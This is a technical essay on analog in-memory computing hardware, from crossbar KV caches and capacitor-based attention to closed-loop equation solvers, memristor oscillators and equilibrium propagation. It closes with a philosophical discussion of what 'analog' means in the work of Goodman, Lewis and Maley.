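
The cache isn't strictly necessary. A system could discard it and rebuild it by running the whole text through the network again, though this would take extra time and energy. On analog hardware, read noise would make the rebuilt keys differ slightly from the old ones, but all the information in them would still come from the text.

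Feng's team moves part of this state into the crossbars in its design. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* points out that an attention layer in a crossbar, unlike an ordinary layer, must be reprogrammed while the model runs. The devices therefore store some information about the current conversation.

Programming them one token at a time would be wasteful, and noisy keys badly degrade the output. The design therefore keeps the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory. The first tokens matter because spare attention in language models tends to go to the first one, so an error there affects everything that follows. When a token is no longer among the latest 120, it stays in a digital buffer until there are enough to fill a batch. A scheduler then writes the batch into the analog array and checks it before switching those tokens over from the digital copies.

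Across nine language models, with noise fitted to measurements from hundreds of chips, storing the whole cache in analog form raised average perplexity from 11.06 to 33.91. Protecting the first and latest tokens lowered it to 11.95.

The scheduler also keeps every token available at every step, from either the digital copy or the analog one. When a batch is written affects which circuit supplies a key and how noisy that key is, but the model still works with the same sequence of tokens. The conductances are state variables that hold past information for as long as it is needed. The chip's designers want them to stay constant between writes, so the computation does not use any change in them during that time.

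Software also determines the order in which text appears, so the same kind of crossbar could run either a model that writes one token at a time or a diffusion language model, which works on a whole passage in several rounds and leaves uncertain tokens open until later. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found that diffusion models lose less quality under analog weight noise than models that write one token at a time. It attributes this to diffusion models committing to tokens later and settling the context gradually. The advantage does not come from noise averaging out over the rounds.

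### Recurrent networks on a crossbar

Recurrent networks are better candidates for having dynamics than transformers are. In the 2024 preprint of their attention design, Leroux and colleagues call a transformer's memory explicit because the network compares the current token directly with many earlier ones. They call a recurrent network's memory implicit because it builds up as the state of the neurons at one step influences their state at the next.

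A network with one neuron is enough to show how this works on a chip. Suppose that its rule is

hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

where x is the input, h is the neuron's state and t counts the steps. Starting from zero, the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 give the states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With 10 µS for one unit of weight, as in the earlier example, the crossbar needs a 5 µS device for the old state and a 10 µS device for the input.

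At every step, a DAC supplies the old state as a voltage, the two currents add up, and an ADC turns the sum into the new state. A digital memory holds that number until the controller starts the next step. The sequence looks like the voltage of a leaking capacitor, but it halves once per step, and the controller sets how long a step lasts. The same four numbers, ending at an eighth of the starting value, take three microseconds if the steps are a microsecond apart and three days if they are a day apart.

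IBM's speech chip runs RNN-T, a full-scale recurrent network, with 45 million weights in the crossbars. The chip has no working memory to store the network's state from one step to the next, so equipment outside the chip had to do this.

### Attention on capacitors

The design by Leroux's team is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that accelerators of this kind have no intrinsic dynamics. Each memory cell, called a gain cell, stores a number as the voltage on a capacitor. The voltage controls a transistor, which passes a current during a read without draining the capacitor. These cells are quick to write and use little energy, so they suit a cache that changes with every token. Leroux's team simulated the circuits but did not build them.

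One set of arrays holds the keys of the last 1,024 tokens, and another holds the values. A query enters the key arrays as pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds. The cells' currents add up on shared wires, and a small capacitor at the end of each wire collects the charge. A circuit turns that charge into a new pulse, longer for a higher score, which goes into the value arrays with no ADC in between. Counters then measure the output pulses, and digital adders combine the results from 16 pairs of arrays. The sequence takes 65 nanoseconds. Once all 1,024 places are full, each new token overwrites the oldest.

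Softmax was an obstacle because it divides each score by a total over all tokens, which requires a connection between all of them. Leroux and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that handles each score separately. It gives zero for negative scores and rises in proportion to positive ones, up to a maximum.

Other researchers want to keep softmax and compute it in analog. Dube, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Softmax with Wide Input Current Range for In-Memory Computing*, point out that a digital softmax takes more work as the number of inputs grows, while an analog circuit can process them all in parallel. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*, an unbuilt design by an independent researcher, also includes an analog softmax. Such a circuit would make one more step of the transformer block analog, but the step would still be a static map because the output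 of a softmax depends only on the present scores.

For attention alone, Leroux's team calculated that the design would be 300 times as fast as an Nvidia RTX 4090 and use 90,000 times less energy. Compared with an H100, it would be 100 times as fast and use 70,000 times less energy. These figures leave out the projections and the feedforward layers, which the design doesn't cover. One attention unit, or "head", uses 6.1 nanojoules per token, and GPT-2 has twelve heads in every layer. About 4 of those nanojoules go to digital control and routing, so even in this design the analog arrays aren't the main consumer.

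To test text quality, the team adapted GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Transferring its weights directly to the simulated hardware would have ruined its performance, because the gain cells don't multiply exactly and the circuit distinguishes only eight levels for each key or value. The team first trained a version with ideal multiplication and all the other hardware limits. With realistic cells, its perplexity was 1,757, and rescaling the signals in each layer reduced it to 21. After further training, the model averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the public GPT-2 and 41.5% for a software model trained from scratch under the same conditions. For a version with 1.5 billion weights, the corresponding figures were 51.7%, 55.1% and 50.2%.

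Because the capacitors leak, a stored value in the simulated silicon cells decays towards zero with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, following the same law as the leaky capacitor described earlier. GPT-2 has twelve layers, so at 65 nanoseconds a layer, a new token arrives every 780 nanoseconds, and the stored values shrink by about 0.016% in between. By the time a token is the oldest of the 1,024, its key and value have each lost about 15%. Together, these losses make its influence about 27% lower than it would be without leakage, provided the score stays in the range where the circuit's response is proportional.

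This leakage did little harm to the model. Leroux and colleagues varied the leakage after training and found the lowest perplexity near the rate used in training. Perplexity rose more noticeably when the loss per token exceeded 0.1%, about six times the training rate. A complete transformer could reach that level, because the other parts of each layer would add to the 65 nanoseconds. The team proposes using oxide transistors, which can leak a thousand times more slowly.

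By the three questions from the circuit analysis, this design has some intrinsic dynamics. The state variables are the capacitor voltages, about 19 million of them for GPT-2. They hold information about past tokens for milliseconds, and their decay makes older tokens count for less. Unlike the values in a digital cache, they change with the physical time that passes between tokens. If the controller paused for 10 milliseconds between two tokens, every stored key and value would shrink to about 14% of its size, and the model would continue from these weakened values.

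The effect is limited, however. Each capacitor loses charge at a rate that doesn't depend on what its neighbours hold, and digital logic still decides when to write, when to read and which token comes next. Leroux's team could reproduce the decay in software by multiplying each stored number by a factor for its age. With the slower oxide cells, the oldest token's key would lose about 0.016% instead of 15%, so the dynamics would almost disappear.

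The team also considered using the leakage to represent word order. A software method called ALiBi represents word order in a transformer by reducing the scores of distant tokens, and this reduction has the same exponential form as the capacitors' decay. Even the mildest setting of ALiBi fades tokens about twelve times faster than the simulated leakage. To match it at the same speed, the cells would need a time constant of about 0.4 milliseconds, and the model would have to be trained with that rate of decay. The leakage would then replace the added numbers that ordinarily give transformers information about word order.

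## Experiments in which crossbar circuits do evolve in time

In the attention design by Leroux's team, each capacitor leaks on its own. Other engineers have gone further by wiring a crossbar into an analog loop, or attaching components that keep changing by themselves, and using the changes for part of the computation. These circuits vary a lot in how much of the computation happens through such changes, and most of them stop changing once they reach an answer.

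### Solving an equation by settling

An open-loop crossbar takes x and returns Ax. The reverse problem, finding the x for which Ax = b given A and b, is harder because every unknown depends on all the others. A closed-loop crossbar can solve it without any arithmetic steps.

In the circuit Ulmann and colleagues describe, the crossbar's conductances represent A. Each row receives a current representing −b and connects to the input of an operational amplifier, which turns a tiny voltage at its input into a large opposing change at its output. The amplifiers' output voltages represent x and drive the columns of the same crossbar. If the crossbar's current on a row doesn't balance the current for b, the difference changes the amplifier's input, and the output voltages shift. With suitable matrices, these shifts reduce the difference, and the voltages settle when every row balances, so that Ax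 − b = 0.

With one unknown, say 2x = 4, the circuit follows this equation (in suitable units of time):

dx/dt = −(2x − 4)

If x starts at 0, it initially rises at a rate of 4. The rate drops to 2 at x = 1 and to zero at x = 2. If x starts at 5, the initial rate is −6, so x falls. The general solution is x(t) = 2 + (x₀ − 2)e^(−2t), where x₀ is the starting value. After three units of time, x has reached 1.995 from 0 and 2.007 from 5, although no part of the circuit has divided 4 by 2.

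Sun, Pedretti and colleagues (2020), in *Time complexity of in-memory solution of linear systems*, derived the equation for any number of unknowns:

dx/dt = −L₀ω₀(Mx − Ub)

Here L₀ω₀ is the speed of the amplifiers, U scales each row according to its total conductance, and M = UA. The circuit settles only if all the eigenvalues of M have positive real parts. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves alone. Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, in which case the voltages spiral, and the real part determines whether they spiral inwards.)

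Two small matrices show why this matters. Take A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and b = (3, 3). The solution is x = (1, 1), and the eigenvalues of A are 3 and 1. Now swap the numbers to get A = [[1, 2], [2, 1]]. The solution is still (1, 1), but the eigenvalues are 3 and −1. Suppose noise makes one voltage slightly higher than the other. In the first circuit, the gap between them shrinks. In the second it grows, faster and faster, until the amplifiers reach their limits. The second equation has a perfectly good solution, and the circuit can't stay there. (U changes only the speed in this example, because both rows have the same total.)

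The smallest eigenvalue also sets how long a stable circuit takes to settle. Sun and colleagues simulated matrices of a type common in statistics, from 3 by 3 up to 300 by 300, and found that the settling time either grew with the logarithm of the size or didn't grow at all. On a digital computer, the work grows much faster than that.

This circuit is a real dynamical computer by the three questions from the circuit analysis. Its state variables are the amplifiers' output voltages, which depend partly on their starting values until they settle, and the circuit finds the solution through their changes. Once settled, the voltages depend only on b and the conductances, so someone who reads only the final values would see a static map, as with an open-loop crossbar. Sun and colleagues call the solution virtually instantaneous and attribute the delay to the amplifiers' limited speed, so even here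 the engineers would rather have no delay.

### Peking University's solver and the AX100

Zhong Sun, the first author of that analysis, now leads a group at Peking University that published a working solver in October 2025. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) put an 8-by-8 array of resistive memory in a closed loop on a circuit board. For 4-by-4 matrices, the circuit settled in about 120 nanoseconds.

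The answers were crude, with an average error of about 19% in one experiment, or roughly 2.4 bits of precision, so the team corrected them in rounds. Suppose a circuit meant to solve 2x = 4 behaves as though the 2 were 2.5. It settles at 1.6. An accurate multiplication gives 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which is 0.8 short of 4. The same circuit then solves 2x = 0.8 and returns 0.32, which brings the total to 1.92. The next round brings it to 1.984. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error, even though the circuit stays equally inaccurate.

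In the Peking system, ordinary open-loop crossbars do the accurate multiplication, three bits at a time, and converters connect the two kinds of crossbar. A personal computer runs the procedure. For one 4-by-4 matrix, the answer reached 24-bit precision after nine rounds. The team also inverted a 16-by-16 matrix by dividing it into blocks. The voltages evolve by themselves for about a tenth of a microsecond at a time, and digital iteration around them raises the answer's precision from 2.4 bits to 24.

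Peking University (2025) reported that a chip could, with future improvements, run 1,000 times faster than top digital processors such as the Nvidia H100. Zuo and colleagues based that comparison on just one of the H100's thousands of cores, and assumed closed-loop arrays much larger than their own and circuits about six times as fast. Using their measured speeds and the block method, they projected about a tenfold advantage for 128-by-128 matrices.

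Anatrix, a company built on the group's work, announced a single-chip version, the AX100, in November 2026. The chip solves a matrix equation in less than 100 nanoseconds and draws about 80 milliwatts, according to company figures reported in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026, *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世*). That is at most about 8 nanojoules per solution. The article doesn't give the matrix size for this time, though size matters less here than it would for a digital chip.

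Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports, citing Anatrix's chief executive, that the chip represents an equation as a circuit and reads the answer once the circuit reaches equilibrium. One use is training neural networks, because some training methods solve a matrix equation to decide how to change the weights. These methods take more work per update but need fewer updates. Anatrix tried one on two small models with under three million weights each, and reports that it cut the work needed for the updates by 92% and 56%.

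Anatrix calls the AX100 the world's first fully integrated chip of its kind. That claim needs some qualification, since *A fully integrated analogue closed-loop in-memory computing accelerator*, by Mannocci, Pedretti, Zhong Sun and colleagues (2026), also describes a chip with the amplifiers and converters on board. Their chip has two 64-by-64 arrays and stores its numbers in ordinary digital memory cells instead of memristors. They used it to track the path of a sounding rocket and to work out the joint angles of robot arms. It also solved systems of differential equations by inverting matrices block by block. The settling of the voltages was only a step in that procedure and didn't trace out the solution over time.

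### Loops with many resting states

Unlike a linear solver, which can settle into at most one state, other closed-loop circuits have many states they can settle into, and which one they reach depends on the circuit's history.

Max-Cut is a standard puzzle with this property. The task is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. With four dots joined in a square, separating the left pair from the right pair puts two links between the groups, while alternating the groups around the square puts all four between them. With 96 dots there are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to divide them, too many to try.

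Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University published a chip for a network puzzle in *Science* on December 3, 2026. According to GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026), the chip represents each dot in the network as an electrical state with two possible values, and memristors encode the links between every pair of dots. In the group's 2023 version, a crossbar did part of the calculation and a computer updated the variables. The new paper's abstract, reprinted in 未玖's *《科学》（20261203出版）一周论文导读* (2026), describes a feedback loop that closes entirely in analog hardware, with no iterative updates or data conversion.

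The chip can get stuck in a division that is better than neighbouring divisions but not the best. To help it escape, the team gradually changes the circuit's behaviour during a run, a technique called annealing. According to GeekRadar, the team built the 96-variable chip, but the fastest time, at most 1 microsecond, comes from a simulated circuit with 800 nodes. That time excludes loading the problem and checking the answer.

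This is a stronger case than equation solving. Two copies of the circuit with the same conductances and inputs can settle into different divisions because they started in different states or were exposed to different noise. The final voltages still hold some information about the past, so the circuit isn't a static map even after it has settled. However, it does settle, as its designers need it to.

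Yang, Duan and colleagues used a memristor crossbar to store the weights of a Hopfield network, in which every unit influences every other, and added a temporary phase of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, so the network's state wanders instead of staying trapped in the nearest mediocre solution. During this phase, the network's activity is much richer than anything needed to solve Ax = b, but the chaos is designed to die away so that the network can converge.

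The 2025 paper *Intrinsic Annealing in a Hybrid Memristor-Magnetic Tunnel Junction* describes a circuit that combines a memristor array with a magnetic component that flips randomly between two states at room temperature. The prototype solved a 24-node Max-Cut problem. Heat causes the flipping, so the circuit gets its noise without a programmed random-number generator.

### Drift that chooses a step size

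*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (*Science*, 2026) describes a chip that uses conductance drift, which is a nuisance in an ordinary accelerator.

A neural dynamical system combines a neural network with a differential equation. The network computes the rate at which something should change, and a solver adds up the changes. Here, the system moves the points of a smooth, closed surface until it matches the folds of a person's cerebral cortex in a brain scan. Because the surface deforms smoothly, it doesn't tear or develop holes.

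A digital solver has to advance in steps, and steps that are too long make its answer inaccurate. For the decay equation from before, dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, one step of 0.5 gives 0.5, while two steps of 0.25 give 0.5625. The difference of 0.0625 suggests that the step was too long (the exact answer is 0.607). With a step of 0.1, the same check gives 0.9 and 0.9025, which are much closer. An adaptive solver spends time repeating this kind of check and shortening its steps until the estimated error is small enough.

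The phase-change chip uses the drift in a memristor's conductance for part of its search for a step size. Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, explains that the chip programs a cell to a conductance that represents a candidate step size. The conductance then drifts predictably, changing the step size. If the drift coefficient were 0.1, for example, the conductance would fall by 21% with every tenfold increase in the time since programming, so a step size of 0.1 would become 0.079 after one such increase. If the estimated error is still too large, the chip sends new pulses and lets the cell drift again. Yang Yuchao, who led the work, told 晋 (2026), in *首款神经动力学芯片问世*, that the drift can be predicted and controlled within a certain window of time.

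In the rest of the loop, other phase-change cells store the network's weights and multiply the inputs by them, and a converter digitizes the results. The solver, a common type called Runge–Kutta, uses the rate of change at four points for each step. It scales the four rates by the step size and adds them to get the next position.

One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds at an error tolerance of one part in ten million. The paper reports that this is 3.82 to 36.27 times as fast as the best earlier hardware for such systems and uses 11.75 to 24.73 times less power. Compared with an Nvidia A100, the advantage for the whole task was 50- to 478-fold, based on both measurements and simulations. Maier's figures suggest that the 478-fold advantage was at the loosest error tolerance. At the strictest tolerance, a full reconstruction took 426 milliseconds.

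According to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), the chip runs at 50 megahertz and has nine pipeline stages for each integration step. An iteration takes about 106,000 clock ticks of 20 nanoseconds each. The chip computes the shape of a brain's surface and does not simulate neural activity.

The chip does have a state variable, the drifting conductance, which holds information about when and how the chip last programmed the cell. Unlike drift in an ordinary accelerator, this drift does some of the computing. But it only sets the step size, an internal parameter of the solver. The surface that the differential equation describes changes in clocked steps, so a chip called a "neural dynamical system" can have very little dynamics of its own.

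### Diffusion models and other differential equations

Image generators are a commercial reason to solve differential equations quickly. A diffusion model learns from pictures that have had noise added until only noise remains, and it generates new pictures by reversing the process. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, 2020) describes both directions as differential equations. The backward equation depends on the score, which indicates how to change a noisy picture to make it more like real data. A neural network estimates the score, and a solver uses these estimates to turn pure noise into a picture.

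Whether a crossbar that helps with this has intrinsic dynamics depends on which component adds up the changes in state. For a particle physics application, *Efficient lattice field theory simulation using adaptive normalizing flow* (2025) uses a resistive memory array to multiply by the network's weights and a digital chip to do the rest. At each step, the crossbar computes how fast the state is changing, but the state is stored digitally. This system passes the test no better than IBM's chip does when it runs a recurrent network.

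The alternative is to let the crossbar's output charge capacitors, whose voltages go straight back to the crossbar as its input. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Resistive memory-based neural differential equation solver for score-based diffusion model*. Their 2024 preprint describes an analog, continuous-time, closed-loop integrator. In a circuit like this, the voltages start as noise and evolve through feedback until they represent a sample, with no discrete steps for a controller to order.

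The timing of the readout also matters. A linear solver can be read at any time after it settles, whereas a circuit solving the diffusion equation runs for a set period, and its voltages halfway through represent a half-finished picture. The same hardware can sometimes solve both kinds of problem. *Voltage-Controlled Oscillator and Memristor-Based Analog Computing for Solving Systems of Linear Equations* (2025) proposes a circuit with integrators that solves sets of linear equations, for which only the final state matters, and can also compute first-order differential equations, for which the solution is the whole path over time.

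Errors are more serious in a circuit whose state depends more on its history. If noise shifts the voltage x in dx/dt = −(2x − 4) by 0.1, the error shrinks below 0.001 within about 2.3 units of time, because the circuit settles at x = 2 from any starting voltage. An integrator that only adds up its input does not settle at a fixed value in this way, so an error of 0.1 stays in the total. *Transcending resistive memory noise constraints for high-precision analogue computing* reports that errors from imprecisely written memristors accumulate over the successive steps of a neural differential equation solver.

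### Learning from two equilibria

In every case described so far, the weights stay fixed during a run, apart from drift. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, uses how a circuit settles to determine how its weights should change.

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error by passing error signals backwards through the layers. On analog hardware this requires extra circuits, and any mismatch between them and the real devices makes the calculation wrong. Equilibrium propagation runs the same circuit twice instead. In the free phase, the engineer applies the inputs and lets the voltages settle. In the nudged phase, a weak force pushes the outputs towards the desired values, and the voltages settle again. According to Ulmann and colleagues, the update to each device then depends only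 on the difference between its squared voltage drops in the two phases.

Two 10 µS resistors in series between 1 V and ground are enough to try this, with the midpoint voltage as the output. In the free phase, the output is 0.5 V. If the target is 0.6 V and the nudge moves the output to 0.51 V, the voltage across the upper resistor falls from 0.5 to 0.49 V, and its square falls from 0.25 to 0.2401 V². The voltage across the lower resistor rises from 0.5 to 0.51 V, and its square rises from 0.25 to 0.2601 V².

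The rule raises a device's conductance if its squared voltage fell and lowers the conductance if the squared voltage rose, in proportion to the change. With a learning rate of 100 µS per square volt, the upper device goes to 10.99 µS and the lower to 8.99 µS. Repeating the free phase then gives an output of 0.55 V, halfway to the target. Each device's update uses only the voltage across that device, without the target value or the state of the other device.

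This works because a network of resistors settles into the voltages that dissipate the least power, given its inputs. The nudge at the output changes voltages throughout the network, so the circuit itself carries the error signal to layers far from the output. This requires signals to travel in both directions, unlike in an accelerator with a converter after every layer. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) proposes a suitable circuit, with a layer of hidden neurons between two crossbars. The circuit duplicates some lines so that it can represent negative weights and still work in both directions.

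A closely related hardware result comes from a 2023 paper in *Nature Electronics* on "activity-difference training" with memristor crossbars, cited in *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation* (2026). The 2023 paper describes training networks on tantalum-oxide crossbars to classify words in Braille, also by comparing the network's behaviour in two conditions.

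Equilibrium propagation has two sets of state variables, voltages and conductances. The voltages settle in a fraction of a second and keep no trace of their starting values. The conductances change a little after each pair of phases, so they accumulate the effects of all the training examples. The system's history therefore matters much more than it does in an equation solver. However, the conductances change because a circuit applies the learning rule to them, and they stop changing when training ends. After that, the network runs only the free phase.

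### Oscillators that don't settle

A few memristors are volatile, meaning they can't hold a setting. A niobium oxide memristor, for instance, switches to a low resistance when the voltage across it is high enough and switches back when the voltage drops. Volatile memristors can't store weights, but one connected to a capacitor and a resistor forms an oscillator.

Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *A fully-memristive trimodal fusion perception system*, combined oscillators of this kind with a crossbar. In each oscillator, a steady input voltage charges a capacitor through a resistor. When the capacitor's voltage passes an upper threshold, the memristor's resistance drops and the capacitor discharges through it. When the voltage falls to a lower threshold, the resistance rises and charging starts again. Between the thresholds, the voltage may be rising or falling, depending on which threshold it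 crossed last. Predicting what the circuit will do next therefore requires two state variables, the capacitor's voltage and whether the memristor's resistance is high or low.

The oscillator's frequency depends on the components and the input. The team's sensor circuit has a 10-nanofarad capacitor and resistors of 4 kilohms and 500 ohms, which give time constants of up to about 40 microseconds. By a rough estimate, the oscillator runs at tens of kilohertz. It uses about 5.1 nanojoules per spike, close to the energy a 10-nanofarad capacitor stores at 1 volt.

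This oscillator works as a sensor. Temperature changes the memristor's thresholds, pressure changes a resistor, and the input voltage changes the charging, so one signal carries information about all three. The team used it to monitor a battery and passed the results to a network in a resistive memory array of about a million cells. The network has 625 inputs, layers of 500 and 300 neurons, and a single output that estimates the battery's remaining charge, for a total of 462,800 weights. Another network, with 187 inputs, sorts heartbeat recordings into five classes.

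The neurons of these networks also contain niobium oxide, and the current through them determines whether they are static or dynamic. At low current, the memristor stays in its high-resistance state and the neuron computes a smooth activation function, which is a static map. At higher current, the same circuit oscillates and produces spikes. A microcontroller selects the mode.

### From rest to rhythm

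The cases can be ordered by how much of the past the circuit's own physics retains and by whether its activity would continue if nobody stopped it.

| Circuit | State that evolves physically | What the evolution does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential-equation solver with digital steps | None that matters | Nothing | After the last step |
| Phase-change "neural dynamical system" | Drifting conductance | Helps choose the step size | After the last step |
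| Closed-loop equation solver | Amplifier voltages | Finds the solution | At its one resting state |
| Equilibrium propagation | Voltages | Finds the output and the learning signal | At rest, twice per example |
| Max-Cut chip | Electrical states of 96 variables | Searches for a good division | At one of many resting states |
| Diffusion solver with analog integrators | Integrator voltages | Turns noise into a sample | At a set time |
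| Niobium-oxide oscillator | Capacitor voltage and memristor state | Turns inputs into a rhythm | When the input is removed |

A GPU program could replace the two solvers at the top of the table, and only speed and energy efficiency would be lost. Equation solving is the lowest-ranked case in which the circuit finds the answer mainly by settling. The Max-Cut chip ranks above it because its starting point can affect its answer, and the diffusion solver ranks higher still because its entire path matters.

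Of these circuits, only the oscillator does not settle to an answer. It oscillates for as long as it receives input, and it would repeat the same cycle for a year if the battery it monitors didn't change. But the oscillation takes place in the niobium oxide and the capacitors. The crossbar next to them multiplies by fixed weights, and in the battery and heartbeat tasks the signals pass forward through it, layer by layer. A crossbar can also connect oscillators to one another so that they keep up a joint rhythm, and the crossbar would then be part of the loop that sustains the activity.

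## What the words "analog" and "brain-inspired" commit a speaker to

Engineers call both niobium-oxide oscillators and crossbars analog, although the oscillators produce a sustained oscillation and the crossbars multiply by fixed weights. Both uses are correct because "analog" has at least four meanings, and a circuit can fit one without fitting the rest.

### Four meanings of "analog"

Most people take "analog" to mean continuous. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this idea precise in *Languages of Art* (1968), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Digital Art* treats his account as the classical one. For Goodman, a set of symbols is analog if it is dense, meaning that between any two symbols there is a third. An example is a notation made of straight lines in which any difference in length, however small, makes a different symbol. Nobody could read it with certainty,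 because every measurement would be consistent with infinitely many lengths. A digital notation has gaps between its symbols, so a reader can in principle tell which symbol a mark belongs to.

*The Density of Symbol Systems* (Guczalski, 2022) argues that this definition doesn't work as Goodman intended. It relies on the symbols having an order, and Goodman's own analysis of order, in an earlier book, covers only finite sets. The order matters because fractions are dense when arranged by size, but not when listed as 1, 1/2, 2, 1/3, 3 and so on, with nothing between neighbours. Conductances have an obvious order, from small to large, so this problem is less serious for a crossbar.

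A crossbar is a mixture of analog and digital by Goodman's test. IBM Research describes its phase-change cells as holding a continuum of values, and the column currents are continuous too. But the inputs to IBM's 64-core chip are 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values, and the outputs are counts. Moureaux and colleagues simulated a small grid with four levels per cell, so even its weights are not dense.

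"Analog" can also refer to continuous values in the network model instead of the hardware, and in that sense it hardly distinguishes a crossbar from a GPU. Bournez and Pouly (2018), in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, class deep learning models as working on continuous values because each neuron's activation is mathematically a real number. They describe TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks, as in many respects a library for analog computations. TensorFlow mostly runs on digital chips, which round each number to one of a finite set of values, at most 65,536 in a 16-bit format.

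Another philosopher, David Lewis, thought continuity was the wrong test. In *Analog and Digital* (1971), he imagined an analog computer that takes in numbers as settings of a variable resistor, so that 137 ohms stands for 137. The resistor might have a sliding contact or a switch that adds one-ohm resistors one at a time. The switch leaves gaps between the possible values, but Lewis held that the computer is analog either way. On his account, a representation is analog if it represents numbers by physical magnitudes that are basic, or nearly basic, in physics. Resistance and voltage qualify, and so does resistance rounded to the nearest ohm. The number encoded in binary by 36 voltages does not, although it too depends only on voltages.

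*Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) gives a more exact definition, in which some physical quantity must always rise, or always fall, as the represented number rises, down to a certain resolution. A clock whose second hand ticks is therefore as analog as one whose hand sweeps, but its resolution is one second. Digital representation encodes a number's digits instead. Going from nine to ten in binary changes 1001 to 1010, so one voltage rises, another falls, and the total is no larger than before.

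Maley supports this with machines that engineers called analog when analog computers were in common use. Some contained a rotating switch that made a voltage jump directly from one value to another, for example from 9.6 to 7.5 volts. George Philbrick, who built analog computers, was already complaining in 1961 that any mechanism with continuous variables was "in danger of being called 'analog'".

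Crossbar weights fit this definition well. In the worked example from the circuit analysis, 5 µS stood for 0.5 and 20 µS for 2, so conductance increased in proportion to the weight. A negative weight is the difference between two conductances, which is still a simple enough magnitude to meet Lewis's definition. Cells with four discrete levels would fit as well as cells with a continuous range.

Maley adds the condition that the magnitudes have to represent something. You could describe almost any circuit with a resistor as multiplying, including a toaster, but nobody uses the current in a toaster to represent a number. Whether a grid of resistors is analog in this sense therefore depends partly on how it is used, not only on its physical properties.

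The word "analog" comes from "analogy". Care, in *A Chronology of Analogue Computing*, dates its technical use to the 1940s. Victorian scientists already had continuous calculating machines but didn't call them analog. Care explains that people built analog machines as models, with a mapping from one physical system to another. Bill Phillips's MONIAC of 1949, for example, modelled an economy with flowing liquid (listed in Bournez and Pouly).

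Maley's main example of an electronic model is a mass of 1 kilogram on a spring, with a stiffness of 16 newtons per metre and some friction. The engineer connects integrators, an adder and a few other parts so that a voltage obeys the same equation as the position of the mass. With the friction Maley gives, the mass would swing back and forth about once every 1.7 seconds, each swing much smaller than the last. The voltage follows the same pattern, but faster or slower if the engineer rescales time. Maley quotes a textbook from the 1960s: "we are not solving equations, we are modeling systems".

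Goodman denied that analog systems have anything special to do with analogy, but some philosophers still treat modelling as their primary feature. Shagrir's *Brains as analog-model computers* (2010) applies this idea to nervous systems and states that "analog-model" does not mean continuous.

It is less clear what a crossbar models. When it runs an image classifier, nothing in it changes the way something in the picture changes. You could say that the grid models the network, since the rows match the inputs, the columns match the outputs, and each crossing matches a connection. In the later essay *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley argues that maps and thermometers represent in fundamentally the same way. That would help this reading, since a crossbar is a decent map of a table of weights. But mapping a table is a much weaker form of modeling than having a voltage oscillate the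 way a mass on a spring does.

The remaining meaning of "analog" is change in continuous time. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, whom Maley criticises on this point, roughly defines analog computers as systems that manipulate continuous variables to solve differential equations. *Memristors for the Curious Outsiders* (2018) uses both time and continuity to distinguish analog from digital computers. It says digital computers use discrete representations in discrete steps, whereas analog computers use continuous representations and often rely on the hardware's natural dynamics for what a digital machine would control explicitly.

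Bournez and Pouly classify models by time and values separately, which is more useful here. In their classification, deep learning models have continuous values but discrete time, while spiking neurons and the standard mathematical idealisation of an analog computer are continuous in both. An open-loop crossbar running a deep network belongs with the deep learning models because it only settles between one controller step and the next.

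| Meaning of "analog" | Defended by | Does an open-loop crossbar fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous values | Goodman | In its currents and usually its weights, but not in its digital inputs and outputs |
| Numbers as physical magnitudes | Lewis, Maley | Yes for weights and column currents; for inputs it depends on the coding |
| A physical model of the problem | Shagrir | Only as a map of the weights; it need not model any process |
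| Evolution in continuous time | Piccinini | No, apart from settling and brief accumulation during a read |

### Pulse lengths and bits

The inputs are the hard case, because many chips don't encode them as voltage levels. IBM's 64-core chip encodes a larger number as a longer pulse. Lewis described a closely related method, used by a machine that multiplies with fluid.

To multiply 2 by 3 on Lewis's machine, you put 2 grams in one container and 3 grams in another. The 2 grams drain at a constant rate, say 1 gram a second, which sets how long the process lasts. Meanwhile, fluid runs from a large tank into an empty container at a rate set by the 3 grams, here 3 grams a second. After two seconds you close the valve, and the container that started empty holds 6 grams. A crossbar with pulse inputs does the same with charge. The current replaces the flow of fluid, and the length of the pulse replaces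 the draining time.

There are only 256 possible pulse lengths, so they fail Goodman's test. They are still an analog representation by Lewis's definition, because he counted the fluid machine as analog even if the "fluid" was one-gram metal pellets.

This chip uses the length of a pulse to represent a number. A chip that used the pulse's height instead would get the same sums, so the buildup of charge during the read is not a good reason to say that the chip computes in continuous time.

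Inputs split into bits, by contrast, are digital for both Lewis and Maley, because no single magnitude grows with the number. When an input rises from 1 to 2, or from 01 to 10 in binary, the pulse for the leading digit turns on and the pulse for the trailing digit turns off. (Maley allows that each digit is a tiny analog representation by itself, since a 1 gets more voltage than a 0, but the same is true inside a GPU.) The weights and the current in each column are still analog, so a single multiplication can have digital inputs, analog weights, analog sums and digital outputs.

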